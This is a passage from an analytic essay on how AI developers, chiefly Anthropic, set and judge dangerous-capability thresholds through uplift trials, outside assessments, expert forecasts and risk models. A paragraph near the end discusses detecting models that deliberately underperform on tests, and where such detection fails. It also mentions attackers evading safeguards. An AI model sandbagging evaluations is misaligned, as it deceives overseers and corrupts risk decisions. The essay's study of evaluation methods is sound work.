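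The consequences of a wrong verdict were limited. AI R&D-4 required a certain level of security, which Anthropic was already using, and a report arguing that the company had addressed the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided to write such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway because it was uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

Later in February, Anthropic said that its capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed them, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". The science of evaluation was not developed enough to give a definite answer.

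Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the passes did not make a strong case that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a slower, large trial in a working laboratory, but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

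We would expect this zone from the odds for a rule-out test. When a model passes a test that most harmless models also pass, the developer learns little, and passing several more tests of the same sort may not help. If a model scored above the cut-offs of six rule-out tests like the one in the earlier example, the chance that it had the capability would rise from 30% to 87% if the tests were independent, but only to 40% if they all measured the same general skill. To narrow the gap, a developer needs to know how much the tests overlap, or needs a good rule-in test.

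Anthropic responded to ambiguous results by adding the safeguards as a precaution. It says this worked inside the company, but that evidence it found inconclusive itself was a weak argument for action by governments or competitors. The third version of the policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which combine capabilities, threats and safeguards into one risk assessment. Anthropic also attributed the change to a political climate opposed to regulation and to the possibility that one company could not provide the higher-level safeguards alone.

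### Thresholds since February

The thresholds have kept changing. By September 2026, Anthropic was using two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2. It bases this largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several weaknesses that had counted against a CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.1.

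The description of CB-2 had changed a few months earlier. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, it originally covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors to develop new weapons. The revised wording requires a model to stand in for scarce, world-leading human experts. Mowshowitz argues that this is strictly harder to meet, and objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy itself. A model that greatly sped up such work without replacing any expert would meet the old description but not the new one. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list updates to this threshold and the one for automating AI research.

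In February, the question for AI research was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Because the doubling criterion is numerical, outsiders can try to estimate the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as three. He disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not trigger the research threshold.

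An estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends to 3 can't show that a company is below 2. The 45 coding problems raised the same difficulty, but here more is at stake and running more tests can't reduce the error. Anthropic would also have to say how many months count as "sustained" and how it separates the effect of AI from the effects of new staff and more computing power.

It would also have to keep the pace of development separate from people's productivity. In the February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had raised the respondent's own productivity by 100%, a doubling, and estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a later figure of four times. Its author thinks that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the "serial labor acceleration", roughly how much faster staff would have to work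 to get the same benefit without AI, closer to 1.5. The same model could therefore be above or below a cut-off of two, depending on which of these quantities a company measures. The Redwood author still considers careful surveys of staff and managers one of the best available ways to measure the effect.

### Outside testers

Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests on Opus 4.6, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision after an internal team had criticised the evidence. Outside testers can check this work, but so far they have had limited time and have relied on the company for much of their information.

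METR has assessed several of Anthropic's 2026 models before release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but would have needed harder ones to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from other information, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

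METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave it five tasks. Anthropic described the results of external testing as consistent with its own verdict on AI research, but METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader who sees only Anthropic's summary could easily mistake METR's results for an independent check of the cut-off.

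METR (2026) was similarly cautious in its November assessment of Mythos 5.2. It found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. METR was not paid for the assessment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

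### Do the cut-offs have to decide anything?

Anthropic's general reply to complaints about individual numbers is that reaching the cut-off on one test does not determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It calls the cut-offs "a useful reference point" and says its leaders decide by considering all the evidence.

There are good reasons to use judgement rather than a strict rule. No single test covers everything a weapons programme would need, and tests stop being useful over time, sometimes between one model and the next. A strict rule would have forced Anthropic to act on the 427-fold speed-up or ignore it, when the useful response was to find out why a new set-up had doubled the result. A rule also gives a company a reason to train or test its models to score just below the cut-off. Even when a model passes six tests, someone has to decide how much those tests overlap,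 because the individual cut-offs don't measure that.

The drawback is that outsiders can't tell what results would have changed the verdict. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have counted as reaching it. In the exercise he quotes, participants worked with the model on two research scenarios, and none of the resulting reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's poor judgment about which ideas were new or important. That may well be right, but readers can't know whether a feasibility score of 5, or an estimate of 30 days, would have changed the decision.

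An overall judgment can also drift. Anthropic often compares a new model with a recent one. In July, for example, it said that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and in September it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Each comparison can be accurate while the total change goes unnoticed. If every model were 10% more capable than the last, no single step would look alarming, but capability would more than double after eight steps. Psychophysicists avoid this problem by comparing every stimulus with the same standard. A developer could likewise compare each new model with both its immediate predecessor and a model from a year or two earlier.

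Developers who rely on judgment can still make it precise. Before testing begins, the people who will decide could write down which combinations of results would change their minds and how likely they think each combination is. After testing, they could give the evidence, with the model's name removed, to several qualified people outside the company and ask each for the probability that the capability is present. If the answers ranged from 5% to 60%, the company would know that its verdict depended heavily on who made it. The company could also include evidence from older models to check whether the same evidence still gets the same verdict a year later.

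A developer can also make the pass-fail verdict matter less. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), they are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. With Opus 5.5, the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards while it worked to make them block fewer harmless requests. In both cases, Anthropic could adjust the safeguards by degrees without first establishing exactly which side of a cut-off the model was on.

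## Linking a capability score to harm

Pharmacists can foresee what a wrong dose would do to a patient. A virologist who checks a model's answer about laboratory work may find it alarming, but can't tell from the answer how much the model raises the chance of an epidemic. That depends on how many people would try to start one, what they could have learned without the model, and whether they would succeed at everything else the attempt requires. Having a thousand virologists rate the same answer would give a more precise measure of their alarm, but not of the added risk.

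### From test score to catastrophe

A simple formula separates the parts of the problem:

added catastrophes per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × q

Here N is the number of people who try in a year, p₁ is their chance of technical success with the model, p₀ is their chance without it, and q is the chance that a technical success leads to a catastrophe. Suppose ten people try, the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and one success in ten leads to a catastrophe. The model then adds about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe. If 100 people try, it adds about 4 points, although the model and its test scores are the same.

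The difference p₁ − p₀ is the uplift. Some researchers report the ratio instead, which can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the second adds 100 times as much risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

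Each step from score to harm needs its own evidence:

| Step | What the developer needs to know | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test score to task success | Whether models with higher scores are better at the real work | Test scores and practical results for the same models |
| Task success to uplift | How much more often people succeed with the model than without it | Randomised trials with people who resemble likely attackers |
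| Uplift to harm | How many people would try, what would stop them, and how bad the outcome would be | Past attempts, intelligence reports and forecasts |

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) follows similar steps, and its evidence gets weaker as the tests get closer to real work. Within a year, the company's models went from below the expert average on virology questions to well above it. In a planning trial, people with Claude wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. But in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, Anthropic found no sign of uplift. Everyone, including those without the model, did surprisingly well, but the tasks were basic.

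Other researchers have found a similar gap between computer work and laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest laboratory trial found no such benefit.

### A trial with 153 novices

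An uplift trial has the same structure as a toxicologist's dose-response experiment. The dose is the capability of the model, and the response is the share of participants who succeed. The psychometric function can describe the result:

P(success) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

The model's capability is x. The floor, γ, is the share of people who succeed with only the internet, and λ is the share who would fail however good the model was, for example because they quit. The uplift is the curve's height above γ.

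In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured two points on this curve. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory, without human help, on five harmless tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

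The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. People with access to a model did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step.

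The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 425 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The models are also more than a year old. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, suggests that the models' age matters. It examined chat transcripts and notebooks from one core task, in which people had to choose materials and a method, a step they could do entirely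 on a computer. The original coding implied that 56 people with models had chosen the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of those 29 went on to succeed. The models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

If all 60 people who ordered materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate of 12 in 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well may also be better at practical work. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as proof that lack of hands-on skill will keep stopping novices.

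Success in a trial can be easier or harder than success outside it. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and split the process into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to arrange both alone. But a real attacker might also have more time and motivation than a trial participant, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because a model could supply the one skill that a trained biologist lacks but still leave a beginner unable to finish.

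Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did not clearly do better on the task examined, and took this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. But the dose here was the amount of use rather than the capability of the model. The researchers also did not assign the amount of use at random, so people may have asked more questions because they were stuck. The estimate was also imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.39 and an interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

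### Testing several models at once

A trial with one model can't show the shape of the curve. The three invented curves below are all consistent with the 2025 result, but they imply very different things about later models:

| Share who succeed | Internet only | 2025 model | Early 2026 model | Late 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat curve | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gradual curve | 7% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
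| Steep curve | 7% | 7% | 15% | 45% |

If the curve is flat, something other than the quality of the advice is holding people back. If it is steep, a developer could go from a model that barely helps novices to one that helps nearly half of them succeed, with only one model in between. A trial that randomly assigned people to the four conditions could identify the steep curve with about 40 people per condition, but it would need several hundred per condition to distinguish the gradual curve from the flat one. Researchers could also plot success against the models' benchmark scores to see whether the scores predict laboratory performance.

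METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with two capability levels. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without a model, so the pilot measured the difference between the two models but not the uplift from either.

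Comparing separate trials is less reliable because conditions can differ. The time limits, for example, differed between Anthropic's virology planning trials. Experts using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an online digest of that model's system card. That is fewer than with the earlier models, but readers can't interpret the improvement without knowing how long the participants had.

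Luca Righetti, a senior author of the 153-person trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and that adding another model is straightforward once the organisers have recruited participants. Time is a bigger obstacle, since the trial took a team of four more than a year and companies released four frontier models while it ran. Righetti suggests running a trial about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. This schedule works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which isn't possible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

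As with the panel's votes, each result would be more informative on tasks that about half of people complete. A result on a task that only 6% complete gives at most about a quarter as much information. Intermediate steps are useful for the same reason, provided that reaching them predicts final success.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Researchers cannot run a trial to measure how much harm results from uplift, so they ask experts to estimate it. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest problem that a hypothetical AI model could solve on a hacking benchmark, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. Repeating the question with harder problems produced a curve from benchmark performance to the probability that the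 attack step succeeds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends this method to models of whole attacks, in which experts estimate dozens of probabilities at five levels of capability.

This method's main strength is that it puts numbers on steps that nobody can test, and states them clearly enough for others to dispute. Its main weakness is that the numbers may be wrong without anyone finding out. Another weakness, noted by participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), is that few people know both a field such as virology and the state of AI well enough to give meaningful estimates.

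The 153-person trial provided a rare check on such estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were:

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
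| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about the work and were furthest from the result, although there were only 17 of them.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3% if a future trial found that 5% of people using models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each extra percentage point of success therefore added about 0.02 points to the forecast risk. These forecasts form a dose-response curve for the last step, though every point on it is an opinion. Risk rose proportionally less than success, perhaps because the forecasters were also counting laboratory accidents and attackers who need no help.

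The middle half of the forecasters' initial estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts but, as with examination panels, people who have seen one another's answers can agree and still be wrong.

Safeguards can also change the estimates as much as capability does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required gene-synthesis firms to screen customers and orders. The same capability score can therefore correspond to different levels of risk, depending on the safeguards in place.

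### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

A Bayesian network breaks an outcome into linked events and gives each event a probability that depends on the events leading to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks because company thresholds for cyberattacks often rest on capability tests alone, with little connection to evidence about real attacks. Its example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people with fake messages.

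Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 messages. Filters let 20% through, 5% of the recipients click, and 10% of the clicks lead to a loss, for a total of 10 losses. If AI makes the messages convincing enough to double the click rate, the total rises to 20. If AI also improves the filters so that only 10% get through, the total falls back to 10. An evaluation of the messages' persuasiveness would measure the increase in clicks but not the improvement in filtering.

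Networks are most useful where researchers can check the individual links, and phishing is a good candidate because it happens constantly. Analysts can add test results, incident reports and expert estimates to the same model, and see which uncertain number affects the total most. The main weakness is that a network contains only the paths its designers thought of. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in early 2025 but was still heavily involved in directing the work. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. A network built around human attackers with AI assistants might have left that path out. Errors also multiply along a path. If each of ten probabilities is 1.5 times too high, the final estimate will be about 58 times too high.

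### Warning levels below the threshold

Under a June 2026 proposal, a developer would keep its capability thresholds for complete weapons development but add intermediate warning levels based on individual obstacles, so it wouldn't have to estimate the whole chain. A warning might depend on how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial, or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. The developer would choose the triggers and the corresponding safeguards in advance.

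The best argument for warning levels is that the present thresholds make "not crossed" too easy to defend. Showing that a model can help someone through an entire weapons project requires evidence about every step, so a developer can deny it by pointing to one step where evidence is missing. Anthropic already acts between its thresholds. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, its level for help with new kinds of weapon, but called this much less clear than its earlier verdicts. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, and it added protections. With warning levels, outsiders would know beforehand when to expect such protections.

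The main weakness of basing a warning threshold on intermediate steps is that removing one obstacle may not change the outcome. In the 153-person trial, participants with access to models got further on most steps but were no more likely to finish. Their results might have crossed such a threshold, and nobody could yet say whether that was a useful early signal or a false alarm. To find out, a developer would need to run trials with newer models and see whether progress on the early steps comes before a rise in completion rates.

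### What result would change the verdict?

In 2025, critics complained that AI companies reported test results without saying what results would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI, for instance, said several tests showed its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it got from the scores to that judgement.

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight companies and thought that a low score on the public benchmarks was good evidence of low risk, but that a high score was compatible with almost any level of risk. Many of the other tests came with too little detail to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, the cut-off for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group. That group scored 25%, which put the cut-off at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100%. Ho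 and Berg still thought Anthropic was right to add safeguards, because its tests could not rule out the danger.

Amazon gave the clearest answer to the critics in 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had used the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the cut-offs in a repeat test.

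Because the researchers fixed the rule beforehand, readers can see which results would have changed the verdict and can criticise the rule itself. Requiring improvement on both new and revised plans reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a model that helps with only one. The required rise of ten percentage points is also lenient for rare outcomes. By the study's lowest average estimate, biological plans written with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. A rise to 12% would more than quadruple that chance but would not count, because it is only 9.4 points. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ratings are forecasts, since nobody can ethically carry out the plans.

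In its 2026 reports, Anthropic is more open about its uncertainty than about what would resolve it. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that Anthropic holds its CB-2 verdict "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that verdict and found that the verdict depended mostly on people's assessments of the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance. Readers don't know what level would have been good enough, as with Mythos 5.2.

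Outside assessors can see more than the public can, but they can't always share it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. Anthropic could have stated its decision rule without revealing any of that evidence.

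### What better measurement can reduce

Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to bring out a model's full ability, is the easiest problem to reduce. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. In the 153-person trial, 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image for help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. A developer can train participants for longer, report the model's unaided score beside theirs, and plot results against elicitation effort. If scores are still rising when testing stops, the developer has found only a lower limit on the model's ability.

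Testers can detect some models that perform below their ability. On 100 two-alternative forced-choice questions, a model that was guessing would get 35 or fewer correct only about 0.2% of the time. A score of 30 would therefore be strong evidence that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. Testers can also use catch trials, which are tasks that the model reliably completes in ordinary use. Neither check would expose a model that answered at random only on the dangerous questions.

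Attackers who adapt are a harder problem. An attacker whose request gets blocked can rewrite it, switch models or split the task into harmless-looking parts, whereas a flash of light doesn't change because an observer missed it. A developer can hire people to attack the system and can repeat the measurement regularly. The results show what those people managed with their time and tools, but a determined attacker may do better.

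Better tests can't make up for the lack of catastrophes to calibrate on. Ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 26%. It would take about 750 years without an outbreak to favour the forecasters' 0.3% over their 0.7% by 20 to 1. Records of past attempts can help with the parts of the chain that no capability test measures, such as how many people try and how often they fail. Gupta and colleagues used such records to set some of their cut-offs. But the attackers in those records did not have these models, and, as Anthropic points out, governments know more than AI companies do about who might try next.
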